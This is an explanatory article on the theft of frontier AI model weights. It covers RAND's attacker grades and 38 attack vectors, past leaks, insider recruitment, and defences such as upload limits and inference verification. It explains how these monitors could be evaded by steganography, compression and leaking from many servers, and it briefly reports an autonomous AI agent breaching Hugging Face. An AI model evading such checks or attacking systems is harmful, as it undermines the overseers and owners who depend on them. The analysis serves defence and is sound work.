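# How frontier AI model weights could be stolen: insiders, servers, clouds and suppliers

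## What model weights are, where copies sit and who would steal them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes its answers by multiplying and adding with a fixed set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts the next word and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error.

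Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they own or rent, and sell access to the models over the internet. Customers send questions and receive answers without getting the weights, so the companies can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without these controls, which gives foreign intelligence services, criminals and the occasional disgruntled employee a reason to want a copy.

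Informed people disagree about whether a state could get such a copy. They mostly use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* classifies the attackers, the defences and the routes of attack. It covers frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, and the danger of exfiltration, which means moving a copy of data out of its owner's systems without permission.

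### How large the file is

In that report RAND (2024) counts as weights every parameter that a model learns in training. One multiplication gives the size of the file:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte (TB). The number of bytes per parameter depends on how precisely the developer stores each one. At two bytes, the same model takes up 2 TB; at half a byte, it takes up 500 gigabytes and usually loses some quality. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders rely on estimates. RAND's figure for GPT-4, "in the terabytes", goes back to a 2023 podcast.

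A one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive but is very large compared with a chatbot's ordinary traffic. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the file equals roughly 170 million such answers. RAND therefore treats size as an advantage for the defender, because a large copy in transit is easier to notice.

RAND chose to study weights rather than an AI company's other secrets partly because the weights are a large file that few people need to read in full, and they are the product of everything the company spent on the model. The architecture (the plan of how the network's parts connect) is so much smaller that an engineer could memorize it, and many people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. A thief who has the weights still needs the architecture, which the structure of the file may partly reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put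 the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at 2024 prices.

### Where the copies sit

Nevo and colleagues list five environments where a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment. A hypothetical trillion-parameter model can show how copies accumulate across these environments.

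During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips and change at every step. Chips fail, so the training software saves the state of the whole model at intervals. Each of these checkpoints is a complete copy of the model as it was at that point, and a run of several months can leave behind many terabyte-sized files.

Researchers then pick a checkpoint to work from. They fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), test it for dangerous abilities, and try out compressed variants, each of which is a new file of some value to a thief. Most of this work does not require unrestricted access to the weights. A well-designed interface can let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model, though building one takes effort and slows people down.

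Internal deployment often comes next, when the company's own staff and software use the model, sometimes well before the public can. The company then releases the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send it requests. Release multiplies the copies, because an inference server, the machine that answers these requests, needs the weights in its memory, and a single server or small cluster can handle only so many users. A popular model therefore sits on a great many servers in several data centres. The developer cannot simply take them offline, since customers expect an answer at any hour. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers.

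In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model on its own equipment, so the developer's security team has little control over who can access that copy.

The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. A company may guard its main store well and still lose the model through a forgotten checkpoint on a less secure system, which is one of the attack routes RAND lists. Among other measures, RAND recommended that developers move all copies onto a small number of monitored systems within about a year.

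### The stages of a theft

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author describes a typical theft. An employee opens a message or visits a web page that runs the attacker's code on the employee's computer. From there the attacker moves to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out.

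1. **Gain access.** The attacker gets a first foothold: a compromised laptop, a stolen password, a tampered supplier, a recruited employee. An insider, meaning a person or software agent using access that the company legitimately granted, starts with this stage already behind them.
2. **Reach the weights.** The foothold is seldom on the right machine. The attacker has to move through the network, acquire more permissions and, if the stored file is encrypted, get hold of a key or find a place where the weights sit decrypted for use.
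3. **Copy them.** Reading a terabyte takes time and can leave traces in the logs.
4. **Move them out.** The copy leaves over the network or on a physical device. The file's size hurts the thief most here.
5. **Run them elsewhere.** The thief needs suitable hardware, the architecture and some skill. The victim no longer has any control over what happens.

A defender who blocks any one stage of a theft stops it, which is why defence in depth uses several independent barriers. RAND recommends two, four and eight independent barriers at its three highest levels of security. If each barrier failed half the time, a figure used only for illustration, and the failures were unrelated, two barriers would both fail in 25% of attempts, four would all fail in about 6%, and eight in about 0.4%.

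The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that the barriers are unrelated. Nevo told Rodriguez that layering works well against an attacker who has one or two zero-days, software flaws that neither the vendor nor the wider security community yet knows about. Against a state that has fifty or a hundred, covering many of the products in use, the layers may all fail together. A trusted administrator may also be able to get through several barriers with the same badge.

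Two routes on RAND's list barely involve these stages. In distillation, an outsider trains a new model on the original's answers. In model extraction, an outsider tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's outputs. Neither requires a break-in, and in most realistic cases neither fully reproduces the original file.

### Five attackers and five levels of defence

The RAND team sorted attacking operations by their resources into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches SL3, for example, if it can probably stop an OC3 operation.

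| Grade | Resources of one operation | Typical examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
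| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state powers such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand people with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

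The grades describe operations, and one state can run operations of more than one grade. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. How much priority a foreign government gives a developer's model therefore matters almost as much as which government it is.

OC3 covers both lone researchers who walk off with a file and ransomware gangs, though the two have almost nothing in common. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups them because defending against either costs about the same, and because in both cases the defender must assume that the attacker has already got past the first line of defense.

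The report also gives a benchmark for each level, a set of measures judged roughly sufficient to reach it. SL1 consists of the protections that come with modern cloud platforms, plus sensible passwords and access control. SL2 is industry good practice without gaps, with weights kept only on servers and copies under central control. At SL3 the company lets fewer people access the weights, makes them work through restrictive interfaces, watches for insider threats and maintains two independent layers of defence. SL4 does not rely on software at the critical points. It requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated in use, even from the machine's operator. At SL5 all weights except the copies that serve customers are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

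*Securing AI Model Weights* said in 2024 that nobody could yet build SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It describes systems at the first four levels as "likely" to thwart the matching attackers, whereas SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attackers at its level. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report.

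### Thirty-eight routes

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They generally required evidence that somebody had used a vector successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, they accepted several experts' word that secret cases existed or, for the newest AI-specific attacks, a majority view that the method was immature but likely to work.

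They then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table lists all the scores and describes the vectors in plain words.

| Category and vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorised code** | | | | | |
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
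| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days in bulk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Using existing credentials** | | | | | |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Credentials left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Undermining access control** | | | | | |
| Weak encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
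| Deliberate backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flaws in the access-control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secrets that break a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Going around the main defences** | | | | | |
| Faulty configuration or policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternative, less secure logins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **AI-specific attacks** | | | | | |
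| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that trigger code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Unusual access to data or networks** | | | | | |
| Reaching networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels (power use, timing, emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
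| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Physical access** | | | | | |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading locks and guards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forcing a way in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
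| Seizure of the site by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Supply chain** | | | | | |
| Services and equipment in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code in the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that hold information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Human intelligence** | | | | | |
| Paid or willing helpers on the staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blackmail and threats against staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
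| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An OC5 operation gets the top score on 20 of the 38 vectors, an OC4 on nine and an OC3 on two. Nine vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for a state (the report's text gives eight, and its summary "about a dozen"). A company that plans only against criminals is most likely to overlook these nine. They include planted job candidates and side channels, in which an attacker infers data from a machine's physical behaviour.

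### What a score means

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on to a 5, which means more than 80%. Each score is for a single operation against one average technology company with SL1 protection. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the score is based on that defence being present. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain. The scores also take into account the attacker's willingness to pay the cost and run the risk.

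So a 5 for an OC5 operation means that one step of the attack would probably succeed against a company less careful than a frontier developer ought to be, not that the operation has an 80% chance of stealing the model. To estimate the probability of a complete theft, a reader has to make further assumptions about the other steps and about how far the real target's security exceeds SL1.

Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 20% chance and an attacker makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a caught intruder puts the defenders on alert. But the scores describe a single attempt, and a persistent state can make many, as the paper itself warns.

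The scores are based on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team collected first estimates, showed the experts a tentative table, revised it and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions, excluding any claim that documented cases contradicted.

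Some parts of the table are therefore more reliable than others. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about attackers up to OC3, whom companies face every day. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and attackers at OC4 and OC5. Most agreed that nobody really knew about the AI-specific attack vectors. So the parts of the table they agreed on matter least for assessing theft by states.

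The authors thought they had probably underestimated what states can do. States develop methods that outsiders do not know about, and a state that already owns the tools pays far less for one more attack than their market price suggests. The authors also assumed a foreign state working in secret. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

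### The public record

By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The first was LLaMA, which Meta developed in 2023. Nevo told Rodriguez that Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish the model anyway. As Nevo understands it, one person with access posted the weights.

The second leak involved Mistral, a French company that publishes its smaller models and sells access to its larger ones. In early 2024 a model called Miqu, similar to the company's paid Mistral Medium, appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive attributed the upload to an over-enthusiastic employee of a client. In RAND's terms, this copy seems to have left through the on-premises environment. In both cases the owner had already given the file to outsiders, so nobody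 had to break in, and neither company could recover its model after it leaked. Nevo regards neither leak as the kind of event his report is about.

No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model since then. The December 2026 Financial Times story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the Israeli site ynet's account, *חשש בארה"ב*.

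The public seems unlikely to hear of a theft by a state. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Detection can also take a long time, partly because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to major companies and American government departments. Nevo added that outsiders do not fully know what they took, because governments classify such losses and companies tend to play them down.

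The public learned who was behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face because both sides came forward. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models were responsible. An intelligence service that had copied a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

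The lack of reported thefts can be weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that some state has copied a given model at 20%, and believes that the public would hear of such a theft one time in ten. Hearing nothing lowers her estimate only to about 18% (0.2 × 0.9, divided by 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8). If the public would hear of it eight times in ten, her estimate would fall to about 5%. Eight in ten is a reasonable figure for a thief who posts the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, or offers them widely for sale, so the lack of reports is fair evidence that no such thief has yet obtained a closed frontier model. For a state that took a copy for its own use, the chance of the public hearing about it is much closer to one in ten.

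## Three views of how exposed the weights are

The public record cannot show whether a state has copied a closed frontier model, so people judge the risk by what intelligence services have done to other well-defended targets, how large the file is, and what a rival could achieve without it. Some conclude that a determined state can take the weights. Others think weights are easier to defend than almost anything else a spy might want. Still others think an AI company has more important things to protect. Some of these views are compatible, and some people hold two of them.

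### The case that a determined state can take them

The best-known version of this opinion comes from RAND's 2024 report. Nevo and colleagues believed that nobody could then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". They did not call the job impossible, and their SL5 benchmark includes measures that still had to be developed, but none that called for novel research. Some of the experts they interviewed were more pessimistic, and claimed that "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to an OC5 operation.

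Pessimists argue mainly from past breaches. Intruders have got into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, and RAND says all of them had invested heavily in security. An AI company would have to do better than they did while continuously serving its models to the public.

States also work on a scale that companies rarely face. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied to a congressional budget committee that China had more than 175,000 hackers. He was speaking to the people who fund his agency, so the number deserves some caution. But even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the thousand people RAND assigns to an OC5 operation would be only about 6% of China's hackers.

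Governments can also get zero-days without finding them themselves. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations, for example, require any researcher or company with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, and punish anyone who shares them with almost any other organisation. The government then passes the flaws to its offensive units, he said. A capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors, and then receive a steady supply of them.

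Another difficulty for the defender is that the routes to the weights are separate, so money spent on keeping out hackers does nothing to stop a bribed engineer. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything the attacker can interact with, and a publicly available model has a large one because strangers have to be able to reach it.

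Some pessimists doubt the companies more than the technology. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) told a conference that American labs were not on track to have even the option of SL5. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to create that option within three years. She listed obstacles that more money would not quickly remove: government security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not American citizens, strict compartments between teams would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the machines. She also left open whether a company could keep serving a model at all at SL5. She thought the effort was probably about three years late, "but it's not over yet".

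The track record is incomplete evidence about weights, because much of what spies take from such places is useful in small pieces, such as a single email or one page of a design. A model is worth little to thieves until they have nearly all of it, and it is very large.

### The case that weights are unusually defensible

The optimists start from the size of the weights. "Unlike most files you might want to secure, model weights are extremely big," Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, for Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that works on AI safety. Few people need to read the whole file, and a server's legitimate output comes from a well-defined process, so the company can check it. The optimists' case also depends on how much the server sends out compared with the size of the file, which Greenblatt called the main uncertainty in his proposal.

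Others had already looked for ways to frustrate a thief who has to copy the file bit by bit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, trace one such defence to Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, in 2023. It works because many different sets of numbers can compute the same answers. If an engineer reorders a network's neurons (the small units that do its sums) and moves their connections with them, the file changes but the model's answers don't. A server that kept making such changes would leave a thief with fragments that did not fit together. Shlegeris also described how a thief might reverse the changes. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of a small model and found that it took little computation, though recovering every layer together looked much harder.

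Greenblatt's proposal was simpler. The company would cap the total data that could leave its inference servers, so that even an attacker who fully controlled them could not get the whole file out. Measuring the data that passes through a few cables is much easier than keeping attackers out of every server. Greenblatt expected that security specialists already knew the idea, and he credited Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Fabien Roger with parts of his version. RAND's report, published a few months later, included hardware limits on output in its SL4 benchmark.

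A company cannot set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need, so the proposal depends on how much text a model writes over its lifetime relative to its size. Greenblatt reasoned that a company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. This ties the amount of text a model handles to the amount it trained on, which by a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model handles are also input, which never has to leave the data center. He concluded that a company's best model would send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain, and in the best case about the same amount.

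Two years later, Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guessed that OpenAI produced about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model was about a terabyte in size. At that rate, six months of text would be about 180 times the size of the model. The guess about output is crude because he scaled it up from the traffic of one marketplace for AI models and combined all of OpenAI's models. If it is roughly right, Greenblatt's range still holds but his best case does not.

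Much of his post for Redwood Research is therefore about reducing the traffic. The strong model would run in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, would run both inside and outside. Because the weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one will write, only the parts it fails to predict would need to cross the boundary. Rejected drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning could stay inside, and the company's own researchers could work in a neighbouring building with its own limit on outgoing traffic. Greenblatt imagined thick concrete walls, one entrance, searches of everyone who left, and several independent meters on the outgoing fibre.

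His post was the fullest early argument for upload limits, but he saw only about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply guarantee the weights against anything short of physical theft. He saw about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting output would be a useful line of defence, without a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and had not had experts review the post.

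Later work looked at the content of outgoing text rather than its quantity. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) suggested having a small language model read outgoing messages and flag any to which it assigned a low probability, as it would to crudely disguised weights. The filter would need little compute compared with the main model. Karvonen thought that a few measures like this, combined with upload limits, might make it almost impossible to finish copying a model before its owner retired it, assuming perfect physical security.

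An attacker can defeat that filter by hiding data in text that still reads naturally, a technique called steganography. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, countered this by checking how the server produced the text. A model picks each token partly at random, but the computer derives that randomness from a starting number called the seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second machine should pick almost the same tokens, and the few differences that occur without tampering come mostly from rounding in the hardware. Text that carries hidden data has to depart from what the model would have written, so a separate, trusted server can look for it by rerunning the answers and measuring how plausible each token is.

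In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker able to use less than 0.5% of traffic, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. The largest model tested was only a few per cent of the size of a trillion-parameter one, and the result holds only if the attacker does not also control the verifying server. The researchers, one of whom worked at Anthropic, did not claim that the check would stop theft altogether. An attacker who knew of it could leak the weights quickly and risk getting caught, or leak them so slowly that the model might lose its value before the copy was complete.

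Developers have begun to act on these ideas. Rinberg notes in a 2026 post that Anthropic has adopted egress limits. He describes them as a backstop that gives the security team time to react, and estimates that a limit high enough to meet customers' needs would, on its own, give the team about a day.

Some experts RAND interviewed were more optimistic than any of these researchers. They thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to keep out every attacker, including the most capable states. They cannot have been relying on hardware limits on output, which first appear at SL4.

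The file's large size protects it only if a thief can't shrink it. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards can shrink it far more than a company would for its own use, although they ran their full tests only on small models. The files that adapt a public model to a private purpose are already small, and Rinberg estimates that they could leak in hours. Greenblatt also conceded that an attacker who controls the servers might leave the weights in place and use the model there without monitoring. He thought this considerably less bad than losing the file, because the company has a chance to detect and stop it.

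### The case that the weights are not the main loss

Stealing a model's weights is only one way for a rival government to get strong AI. It can also train its own models on the original's outputs, learn how the company built the original, or wait until someone publishes a model as good.

Concern about distillation grew after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed large campaigns against their models in February 2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* connects these campaigns to American export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead in computing power, and distillation "undercuts that logic at the software layer". The article calls for sanctions against the Chinese companies involved. Better data-centre security would not help much, because distillers use the models as customers.

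It is less clear how much the campaigns achieved. The same article acknowledges that the gain from any one of them "is difficult to measure from the outside", and RAND's experts did not rate the method highly in 2024, even for states. The disclosures are good evidence that companies will try it on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models match the originals.

The company's methods may be harder to guard than the answers or the weights. Thiergart called algorithmic secrets "a much harder payload to secure", since some of them amount to a couple of lines of code. An upload limit is useless against something that short. A thief who understands a method can also apply it to the next model, whereas a stolen model stays as it was when it was taken. RAND (2026) has since applied the framework of the weights report to protecting algorithmic insights.

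Waiting for Chinese models to catch up may also cost less than stealing an American one. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If that gap holds, stealing a new American model would save a Chinese company perhaps seven months, minus the time the theft took.

Thiergart accepts that China may be catching up and still wants SL5. She expects that once AI systems do much of AI research, two closely matched countries will have strong reasons to sabotage each other's models, and a company sabotaged at the wrong moment might never recover its position. The defences that stop a spy from copying the weights also make them harder to tamper with. She therefore sees a narrower gap as a reason to spend more on security, although most of the benefit no longer comes from preventing theft.

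### How the views fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the loss is broken into parts:

expected loss = chance that a thief reaches the weights × chance of getting them out × what the copy adds to what the thief could have anyway

Pessimists talk mostly about whether an attacker can reach the weights, advocates of upload limits about whether it can get a complete copy out, and those who worry about distillation or methods about how much advantage the copy would give. One person could hold all three opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a state a 90% chance of reaching a model's weights within a year and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting a complete copy out past the limits. She should then put the chance of theft at 18%. If she also believes the copy would give the state only a third of the advantage that people fear, the expected loss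 is 6% of the feared loss.

In their proposed defenses, Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the inference server, and Greenblatt wanted a limit that would survive a total compromise of the servers. Both accept most of what the pessimists claim about break-ins.

However, the middle term of the formula, the chance of getting the weights out, depends on the route. The egress limit does not affect an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, so the chance of that theft succeeding depends on searches at the door. If a company secures only its network, the main effect may be that a foreign intelligence service recruits an insider instead. A 20% figure for the network therefore does not apply to the company as a whole.

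Some of the experts RAND consulted said that SL3 is enough against everyone, while others said that defending against an OC5 operation is hopeless. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only about details of SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what a company needs at all, and argued most about measures that would reduce productivity, hinder collaboration and harm company culture. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most.

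Six questions account for most of what is left.

1. How few people need access? Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to reach them falls to something like the low tens. Others called so deep a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo offered an illustration on the strict side. If 50 employees can read the whole file, and their employer is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all of them stay honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The calculation treats the 50 as independent. It also applies only to people who can copy the file, so interfaces that prevent copying let a company keep more staff at work on the model.

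2. Can a company trust its own servers? Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". The software depends on sprawling collections of outside code, and hardly anyone audits the firmware (the built-in software) of the chips. Advocates of upload limits accept this and put their trust in smaller, simpler machines around the servers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production.

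3. Can a terabyte leave unseen? Limits on output divided RAND's experts sharply. Some called them an "incredibly useful prevention tool" that would barely affect legitimate customers. Others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

4. Do many hosts multiply the risk? Every additional site gives an attacker another place to try. It also serves only some of the customers, so the company can set a lower limit there. An attacker who controls many sites at once gets the advantage back: Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the file before anyone can intervene.

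5. Can anyone check the suppliers? At SL3 RAND already wants the company to monitor its full supply chain, down to the air conditioners. At SL5 it wants software and hardware only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart thinks there is no time to bring the supply chain home, so labs will need other controls to compensate for suppliers they cannot vouch for.

6. What is a copy worth? Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once a better one appears. He accepted that this matters in a race between countries, but thought that a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Against a seven-month gap, that sounds too long for China's best companies, though it may be right for a country far behind them. Nevo worried more about people who would use a model to do something terrible, and for them it makes no difference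 that a better one exists.

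## Insiders: people and software agents with legitimate access

An employee who is allowed to read the weights already has the access that an outside hacker spends months trying to get, including a password, a badge and a reason to be in the building. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The SL2 benchmark, which amounts to good industry practice, does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

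Much of the harm that insiders do is accidental. Someone answers a phishing email or leaves a password exposed, and an outsider exploits the mistake. Better training and stricter settings reduce this kind of harm, but they do little to stop an employee who has decided to steal or to help a thief.

### How a state recruits

RAND lists bribery as one of five ways to reach a company's secrets through people. It uses the term broadly, for any case in which an outsider pays or persuades an employee to help. The outsider may offer money, encourage a grievance or political cause the employee already has, or ask for a favour. Some employees never realise they have taken a bribe, because the money is presented as a fee for trying out a new product.

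Extortion uses threats against the employee or the employee's family. People without government backing can do it too, and RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives. Recruiters can also create the leverage. They persuade the employee to break a small rule, perhaps by copying one harmless file, and then threaten to report it unless the employee goes further.

In candidate placement, a state trains people first and lets the company hire them. This costs more and takes longer, but many employers look for the same qualifications, so a large intelligence service can use agents it trained long before it took an interest in a particular AI company.

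A state can also put pressure on the whole organisation. It might make an innocent-looking investment or grant, then use its influence to demand access or promote a partnership that provides it. The company may never notice. RAND cites a 2020 case in which the US Justice Department accused Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, of using its legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

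The fifth way is access that some or all of the company's leaders knowingly approve, often in secret and sometimes for payment. RAND illustrates it with Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court permission. The example is therefore more relevant to what a company's own government might do than to a foreign government's methods.

RAND thinks recruiting an employee is easier and less risky than many people imagine, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. Most employees would refuse a foreign agent who openly asked them to betray the company, and some would report it. But an employee who thinks the company is too secretive may hear from someone posing as a campaigner for openness, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast may hear from someone who claims to want it slowed. The first contact is often a business or academic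 offer, or a romance, and may begin at a conference or online. If the employee reports the approach, the company learns only about the false identity.

An insider recruited by an intelligence service may need to do only one small part of the theft, whereas a lone thief has to plan the copying, hide it and find a use for the file. According to press reports cited by RAND, the operation that used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's nuclear programme set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz site, where he allegedly plugged in a USB device. A state targeting an AI company might similarly want to recruit people who have no access to the weights, such as a technician who can enter the right room.

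### Linwei Ding and Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is probably the fullest public record of an insider theft at a leading AI company, though it did not involve weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a network card that connects them.

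Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, called Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google seems not to have noticed Ding's uploads for about a year and a half. The first was on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Google began to investigate in December 2023, according to DTEX's *What the Google AI theft case reveals about Chinese talent plans* (2026). DTEX, which sells protection against insiders, says Ding then signed a statement about deleting material without disclosing his earlier transfers. On three days in December 2023, a colleague used Ding's badge at Google's California office while Ding was in China pitching to investors. Less than two weeks before he resigned,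 Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

The Ding case is only partial evidence about weights, because the files were small. Even at a megabyte a page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model is 500 times as large. Google did not notice the files leaving, but it might have noticed a transfer of that size. The case does show that an employee with legitimate access could take valuable secrets piece by piece over the course of a year, and that badge records could show him in an office when he was in another country.

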